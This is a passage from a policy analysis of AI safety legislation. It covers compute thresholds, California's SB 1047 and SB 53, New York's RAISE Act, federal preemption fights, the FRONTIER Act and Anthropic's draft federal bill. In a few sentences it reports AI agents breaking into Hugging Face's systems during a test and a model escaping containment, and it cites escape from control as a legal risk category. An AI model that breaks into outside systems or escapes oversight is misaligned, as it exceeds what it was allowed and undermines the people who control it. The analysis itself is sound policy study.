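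| New York RAISE Act (as first passed, 2025) | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Large developers | Adopt a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Providers of general-purpose models, presumed to pose systemic risk | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |

American lawmakers set the threshold just above the amount of compute developers had already used to train a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, said in a California State Senate press release that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost over $100 million and be substantially more powerful than any existing system. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California kept this threshold in 2025 even though the executive order that had used it was no longer in force.

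BIS also wanted reports on computing clusters that had not yet trained anything. Its reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, which about 100,000 H100s would reach at the chip speed used earlier. At 40% of its full speed, a cluster that size would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A developer with 32,000 H100s would have been below the cluster threshold but would still have had to report its three-month training run.

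The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the most demanding of the American rules, required a developer to have its safety protocol and shutdown mechanism ready before training began. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no standard for how well they must do it.

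### How much work would reporting have been?

When BIS proposed the reporting rule, it estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined (Federal Register, 2024). It judged that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

If 15 companies reported: 5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours each

If five reported: 5,000 ÷ 5 = 1,000 hours each

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the estimate comes to two months of one person's time per company in the first case and six months in the second. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year, or 1% of the $100 million that Wiener expected a single training run of this size to cost.

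BIS's estimate of the hours may be too low. BIS did not break it down, and after each notice it could have asked about subjects beyond those listed in the rule. A company would then have had seven days to answer any request for clarification. But companies would have had to report only the results of safety tests, not run new ones, and a company with nothing new to report could have said so in an email. Developers were probably more worried about the sensitivity of the information than about the hours. They would have had to tell the government which training runs they planned for the next six months and how they protected their model weights. BIS promised confidentiality and asked for advice on how to store the answers.

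BIS justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. Officials wanted to know whether military suppliers could rely on American models, and they used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries important to national defence. BIS had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and the proposal would have made such surveys regular.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote to Californian politicians three weeks before BIS published the proposal. Their letters are evidence of their views on SB 1047 and, in OpenAI's case, on the executive order, but not on quarterly reports.

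### The fight over SB 1047

Anthropic never fully endorsed SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. After they adopted many of its changes, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

Anthropic did not object to the bill's compute threshold. Amodei noted that people had debated the number extensively, but he was satisfied that the bill focused on models that take substantial resources to develop. He expected it to affect Anthropic and other large labs while largely exempting smaller ones.

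Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could act against a developer before its model had hurt anyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a mid-2024 version of the bill that put a new Frontier Model Division in charge of oversight. Anthropic thought binding guidance from such a body was too rigid for a young science, and legislators removed the division. Amodei remained uneasy about the state's power to set requirements for auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He also complained about short deadlines for reporting incidents and whistleblower protections that he thought people could abuse.

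Another of Anthropic's objections to SB 1047 is in tension with its views on exports. The bill would have made operators of large clusters check whether a customer intended to train a covered model, and in August 2024 Anthropic wanted that requirement removed. Eight months later, in its comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, it asked that agreements with foreign governments address remote access from China to chips. Both measures depend on a cloud company knowing who is using its computers and why. Anthropic could argue that Chinese access is a matter for the federal government, but it was still asking for a lighter check at home than it later wanted abroad.

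OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that national security and competition with China required federal rules rather than a patchwork of state laws, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California (OpenAI (2024)). Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon did object to the state's Attorney General and a new state board overseeing protocols on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He did not criticise the audits, the shutdown requirement or the compute threshold, and did not mention the threshold's figure of 10²⁶.

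Kwon also praised Executive Order 14110, which used the same threshold. His praise is weak evidence of support for a federal compute rule, because he described the order as containing "a series of voluntary commitments" when its reporting duties were compulsory. The bills in Congress that he named would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for education, none of which requires putting a duty on OpenAI. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but in 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership rather than binding rules.

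Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern about SB 1047, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta warned that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to developing and deploying AI. This objection concerns the bill's economic effects and doesn't show what Meta thought of using training compute as a trigger. Meta had a particular reason to dislike the bill's duties, because it releases model weights for anyone to modify and would have had to take reasonable care over what modified versions could do. The bill's supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still release an open model if it tested the model for safety and reasonably judged the risks acceptable.

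Elon Musk, who controls xAI, took the other side. He wrote on X on 26 August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill, which would have bound his own laboratory. Musk was giving his own view, so the post is weaker evidence of xAI's position than a signed letter would be.

### SB 53 asked for less and won more support

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, the power to stop releases and the checks on cloud customers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators then narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused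 harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In a letter, it told legislators that the bill would turn practices it already followed into legal duties, and that without such a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This argument also serves Anthropic's interests, because a company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires one and gains if a rival has to match it. But Anthropic went beyond a general call for regulation by supporting binding duties on its own training runs, including penalties for breaking its published commitments.

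In August 2025 OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53, but the final law gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. State officials may accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules if it is at least as strict, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The provision does not cover the safety framework, and the European code would not qualify because it is not a federal standard.

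Anthropic was the only large developer on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI appear on neither list, which suggests that they took no public position on the final text, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but their letter does not establish the positions of companies that did not sign it.

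The associations said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also thought companies might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident, although the law lets a developer amend its report later.

### New York and the European Union

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a tougher bill than California's SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when she signed it, while calling for federal legislation.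 Their praise is weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's letter on SB 53, because a company risks less by praising a softened bill at its signing than by lobbying for a bill while legislators can still change it.

The EU's threshold is part of the AI Act, which developers must obey if they sell models in Europe. Signing the code of practice, a set of commitments that helps a company show it is complying, was voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025, though Google remained concerned that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the duties that apply to models above the threshold, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what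 the Act required.

Kaplan's complaint was again about duties, and it doesn't show what Meta thought of 10²⁵ as the trigger. A signature doesn't show that a company likes the threshold either, because the law would have applied to the company even if it had refused to sign.

### Is training compute a good measure?

Newsom made the best-known case against the measure in his veto message. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) add in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that companies can redesign their products to escape a rule tied to a technique. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, some seed producers used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations instead.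 The resulting crops also had commercially useful traits, and may have been no safer than the regulated ones.

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027, below even the European threshold. Wiener anticipated this in his first version of SB 1047, which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, also covered models below 10²⁶ that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as those above it. But a developer could not have been sure before training whether its model would be covered, and legislators replaced this test with the $100 million cost requirement.

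Later compromises made it harder to keep the compute threshold up to date. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the threshold by regulation from 2027. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but legislators removed it in response to opposition. California's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Pressure from opponents of regulation therefore helped make the threshold fixed, though they can fairly say that a fixed number will go out of date.

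A second weakness is that developers can improve a model's answers by spending more computing when people use it. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token it produces. For a model with 100 billion weights:

One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations

One hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each: 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000,000 = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The second method uses a thousand times as much computing and may solve a problem that the first cannot, but the model's training total stays the same. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason at length effectively. It does not count the computing used for reasoning once the model is on sale. BIS's proposed limit on clusters would have covered some of that computing indirectly, because it was based on the machines' capacity rather than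 on the models their owner had trained.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If a large model with 100 billion weights writes a trillion tokens, and a small model with 10 billion weights trains on them, the totals are:

Writing the text: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ operations

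Training the small model: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate training data. Even with that included, the total of 2.6 × 10²³ operations is less than a thirtieth of the European threshold and about a four-hundredth of the Californian one. The version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, however many operations it took. Such a rule can be difficult to apply when an outsider distils a model through its public service without telling anyone.

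A training-compute threshold can also cover too many models. Wang and colleagues give the example of climate models, which need a lot of computing but pose no comparable danger. SB 53 avoids this by covering only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. BIS's proposal was broader, requiring notice of any AI training run above 10²⁶ operations.

### A filter can still miss things

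Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, reply that training compute is only a first filter. Even Wang and colleagues, who would prefer to regulate how people use AI, accept technical thresholds as a last resort. They set three conditions: rules that ignore the technology must be impractical, the risk must be severe and plausibly due to the technology itself, and the benefits must outweigh the harm. They think catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, may justify action before anyone builds the system, and a compute threshold allows this.

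How well the reply works depends on what the law requires once a developer crosses the threshold. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The law uses training compute to determine which companies are covered, and those companies then use tests of the model to guide their decisions. If the law wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra paperwork. SB 1047 would have attached much greater consequences to the same threshold, including possible penalties and a ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Those consequences would still have depended on the model's risk, but a developer included by mistake would have had to pay for audits and prepare a shutdown system.

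Keeping duties light does not address dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold. A distilled model that can help someone make a weapon remains unexamined whether the penalty above the threshold is $1 million or $30 million. The EU can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, such as its measured abilities or number of users. California has no equivalent power, and its legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

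### Why California added a revenue test

SB 1047 protected small developers by requiring a training cost above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. That protection would have grown as computing became cheaper. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 time:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million hours

$100 million ÷ 69 million hours ≈ $1.44 an hour

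At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $139 million and the bill would apply to the model, but at $1.20 an hour it would cost $83 million and the bill would not apply. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, using average market prices.

SB 53 replaced the test based on a model's cost with one based on the company's size. Developers face the full duties only if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they raised the figure from $100 million in response to opposition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the aim as directing compliance towards the largest AI companies. The amended RAISE Act uses the same figure.

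The revenue test exempts none of the main companies discussed here. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon far exceed $500 million through their other businesses, and because affiliates' revenue counts, a large group cannot avoid the full duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned billions of dollars in 2025. The test benefits well-funded start-ups with few sales. A laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing could pay for several training runs above the compute threshold without having to publish a safety framework. Fast-growing companies also have more time before the full duties apply. If a company's revenue rose from $300 million in 2025 to $900 million in 2026, those duties would begin in 2027.

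Trade associations objected that SB 53 would exclude dangerous models from small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's advisers had also warned against tests based on a developer's size. But DeepSeek is a poor example, because its V3 model, released in December 2024, fell about thirtyfold short of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would have been excluded whatever the company's revenue. V3 used 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The associations also wrote as though SB 53 covered only companies with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers that pass the compute threshold must still publish basic information about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks.

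## What have developers asked for in federal law that overrides state law?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state safety rules for AI companies and offered voluntary cooperation in return. By October 2026 Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft law that would also override some state rules, but would put binding duties on frontier developers, including Anthropic.

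The effect of preemption depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. If Congress sets no federal standard, preemption only removes duties. A weak standard, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, would require large developers to do roughly what California's SB 53 already requires, but for one government instead of several. A strong standard might add outside audits or a power to halt dangerous models. A developer that asked for a strong standard would be asking for more regulation than it has now, even if it also wanted federal law to override state laws.

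### OpenAI's offer in March 2025

In OpenAI's filing for the AI Action Plan, Lehane proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department. Officials would learn about new capabilities and risks, and could test models at secure federal sites. Participating companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. They would also be shielded from liability, including through preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed the previous September.

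The filing offered the relief as a reward for taking part, so a company that stayed out would presumably still have had to obey state law. But it proposed no test that participants had to pass and no penalty for withholding results, so it amounted to preemption without a binding federal standard. A footnote acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

Lehane supported the request by citing 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The count is weak evidence of the burden on developers, because most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single national standard, later counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of those laws had nothing to do with frontier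 models. When members of Congress set out in 2026 to replace state laws on frontier safety, they named California, New York and Illinois.

### Do state laws help China?

Lehane argued in his filing that state laws would help Chinese developers. California can fine OpenAI, which has offices, staff and customers there, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a laboratory in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. The American company therefore bears a cost that its Chinese competitor avoids, and Lehane thought America's lead was already narrow. He added that state laws might reduce the quality of the training data available to American developers.

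Lehane was right about enforcement, but a federal law would have the same problem, since the federal government cannot easily fine a company in Hangzhou either. His argument supports light rules at every level of government, but it isn't a reason for those rules to come from Congress. His reason for that was a separate complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

Supporters of binding federal rules have used the China argument too. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June 2026 draft described below, said fifty different state laws should not cause America to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The draft would have required the largest developers to undergo federal audits, which Chinese laboratories would not face.

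How much a law helps Chinese competitors also depends on how much it burdens developers. SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework, which costs very little compared with a $100 million training run, so it seems unlikely to change the race. Lehane's argument is more persuasive for SB 1047, which could have delayed a model or blocked its release.

### What Google and Anthropic requested

In March 2025, Google also asked for federal law to override state law with a unified national framework for frontier models, but the request doesn't show how strict Google thought the rules should be.

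In its filing that month, Anthropic asked that the government be able to test powerful models for national security risks. It wanted the Commerce Department to keep the AI Safety Institute, which already had testing agreements with AI companies, and asked for secure computing and a team of specialists to run the tests. It also said that developers, itself included, should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Its national security recommendations did not include preempting state law.

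The two companies' positions partly overlapped. OpenAI suggested that a redesigned AI Safety Institute could run its proposed partnership, and Anthropic was not yet asking for compulsory tests but described the evidence that would justify them. However, OpenAI wanted cooperation to earn relief from state rules, while Anthropic thought it might lead to binding federal rules.

Anthropic also preferred federal rules. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, it said Congress was the best place to address frontier safety but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

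### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress's first serious attempt at preemption was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years but contained no federal standard. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

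The ten-year moratorium on every kind of state AI law went much further than OpenAI's proposal, which covered only frontier model security and only participating companies. OpenAI's filing is therefore poor evidence that it wanted the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in a New York Times essay that June and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

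Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws tried again with the defence policy act for 2026 and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the same bill, so Nvidia got the relief it wanted on chips but not on state laws.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to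 eliminate state laws. The order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding, and did not claim to repeal any state law.

xAI went to court over a state law itself. It sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as the Justice Department did, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a milder law before any court had ruled. The suit shows that xAI was willing to fight a state AI law, but Colorado's duties did not depend on training compute, and Elon Musk had earlier favoured SB 1047, whose duties did.

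In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An earlier proposal suggests what a weak standard might contain. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, published in October 2025 by a former government official, would have stopped states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. In exchange, frontier developers would have had to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks, though no auditor would have checked whether the tests were any good. Developers of widely used models would have had to publish how they intend those models to behave. Anyone harmed could still have sued under ordinary liability law.

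CCIA's case for preemption is based partly on an estimate that it would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed.

### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

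The draft offered a strong federal standard on catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance every six months. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so a 30-day violation could have brought a fine of $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and does not require audits.

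But the draft would preempt state law on more subjects than its new duties covered. Trahan's office said it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Neither law is about catastrophic risk, so a safety audit would not replace what they require. On those subjects, the draft came close to preemption with no federal standard.

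In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had put forward. But because its preemption was so broad, he thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed it. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, opposed any preemption of state authority over AI development. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, later said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

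### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split up the draft and put its safety provisions into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a domestic compute rule. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Larger companies have more duties:

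| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire licensed evaluators to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

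A large developer could not train or run a frontier model without a current registration. This is a much weaker requirement than an export licence, because the company only has to file a statement and pay a fee. The evaluators matter more, because they would judge whether a company's safety framework and safeguards are good enough for the risk. An auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own framework, and a company could follow a poor framework perfectly.

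Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring those models under the Act.

The bill also narrowed the preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. California's rule on training data would probably survive. The word "new" could mean that the bill bars only further duties, but the summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, all of which predate the bill.

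There is little evidence of what developers thought of the FRONTIER Act. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but he was describing the developers as a group. Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence because it shows which parts of the act the company would write differently.

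### Two changes of position in 2026

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported. The call came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test, and was a clear change from the voluntary partnership of 2025. How much OpenAI's position changed in practice depends on which duties it would accept, since mandatory rules can still be light, and on whether states could add to those duties.

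Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June. On preemption, it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework would cover developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

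In one respect, that test is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's. Suppose a start-up spends $1.5 billion in its first year and sells nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover it because of its spending. The FRONTIER Act would require the start-up to report on its models and incidents, but not to have a safety framework or an audit, because its revenue is below $50 million.

### Anthropic's draft bill

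On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law on Capitol Hill. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would periodically assess each company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on their findings.

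Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* gives a detailed account of Politico's report. Together with what lawyers wrote after reading the text, it allows a comparison with the FRONTIER Act:

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with Commerce; no licence |
| Warning of imminent danger | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours | The same |
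| Harm needed to stop a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Cause of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from control |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
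| Detailed rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and evaluators | Commerce has almost no power to make rules |
| State laws overridden | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Rules on the same three subjects, and possibly state orders to suspend a model |

Both bills would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. They differ most on who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order and defend it afterwards. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless he made a new finding. He would have to give his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and prove his case if the developer asked for a hearing.

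Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 as quickly as the June order did, but only after a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, he would have had to persuade a judge. Anthropic says the bypass revealed only a few minor software flaws, which would have been hard to present as an imminent danger to more than 50 people.

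The draft would therefore have protected Anthropic from the kind of order it had faced four months earlier. The safeguard still has merit, because Lutnick had acted without publishing his evidence and a court would have asked to see it.

### What the critics said

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, called the draft unacceptable. He thought it had stronger preemption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, which was already a compromise, but credited it with stronger transparency. In his view, Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

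Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, made the most specific objections to the draft. The Commerce Department would have to show in detail that no alternative to a suspension could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement. The draft also told the court to weigh a suspension's harm to the developer, but listed no considerations on the other side. Calvin thought this would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

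Calvin also read one clause as an attempt to prevent states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. Eight states suing OpenAI had already asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the draft could have denied states that remedy while setting a very high bar for the federal government to use it.

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers by proposing a bill at all. He preferred its terms on auditors' access to information but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and he wanted new bills to go further after the summer's incidents. He also criticised the lack of licences for evaluators. Developers choose and pay their evaluators, so without licensing, evaluators could compete to offer the cheapest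 and least troublesome assessment.

Bullock suggested a reason for the weaker powers unrelated to profit, which is that rulemaking and emergency orders are the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Both Mowshowitz's explanation and Bullock's fit the text, and after the June order Anthropic had reason to worry about both its revenue and the misuse of government power.

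### Did the draft meet Anthropic's own condition?

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, accused Anthropic of breaking its own rule. Anthropic's June framework opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the draft federal law fell short of the framework and was weaker than some existing state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered.

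Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced in a second post on thezvi. Cimino said the draft put the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He wrote that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He conceded that the preemption clause needed work, and said Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

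That addresses only part of Calvin's complaint. A state rule requiring a developer to be able to switch off its model is different from a state court's power to order a shutdown.

Cimino said that courts could act quickly on suspensions, as they do in emergencies over workplace safety or dangerous chemicals, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue later. Cimino also said the draft did not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, a future Commerce Secretary might be able to send another letter like the one sent in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. That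 might protect Anthropic better than its own draft would.

Mowshowitz was partly mistaken when he wrote that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything because it did not kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. His criticism of that threshold is fair for the power to stop a model, and it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act. But Cimino said the draft required developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which would seem to cover the attack. The FRONTIER Act also lists loss of control as a reportable incident, with no minimum damage.

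Anthropic's draft would have set binding federal rules for the company's own models. The rules were stronger than the White House wanted, and they went beyond SB 53 by requiring outside evaluation. But the draft's concessions on enforcement make it hard to call the standard "very strong", and its preemption clause went further than the company's June position seems to allow. Cimino's promise to revise the clause suggests that Anthropic saw some of these problems too.

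### A federal minimum instead

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers from January, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In a summary dated 19 November, she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may set stricter rules. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state law allowing 15 days would be overridden, but one requiring a report within 24 hours would remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

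A federal floor would give developers much less of what they asked for in 2025. States could still pass stricter laws, so state laws would continue to differ, which OpenAI and Google had both wanted to avoid. Some laws would also be hard to rank by strictness, since a state might allow a longer deadline but require reports on more kinds of incident. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, said that preemption was not an end in itself and that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". A floor would provide one only if most states kept to the federal minimum. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

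## What do comment filings, lobbying disclosures and election spending show?

Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill only after Politico reported it, and most lobbying gets no such coverage. Public records provide some of the missing information. In a comment on a proposed rule, a company states what it wants, but writing one takes little effort. A quarterly lobbying report shows how much the company spent and which bills its staff worked on, but not which side it took. Election spending shows which candidates a donor prefers, and it often pays for advertisements that never mention AI.

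### What a comment can show

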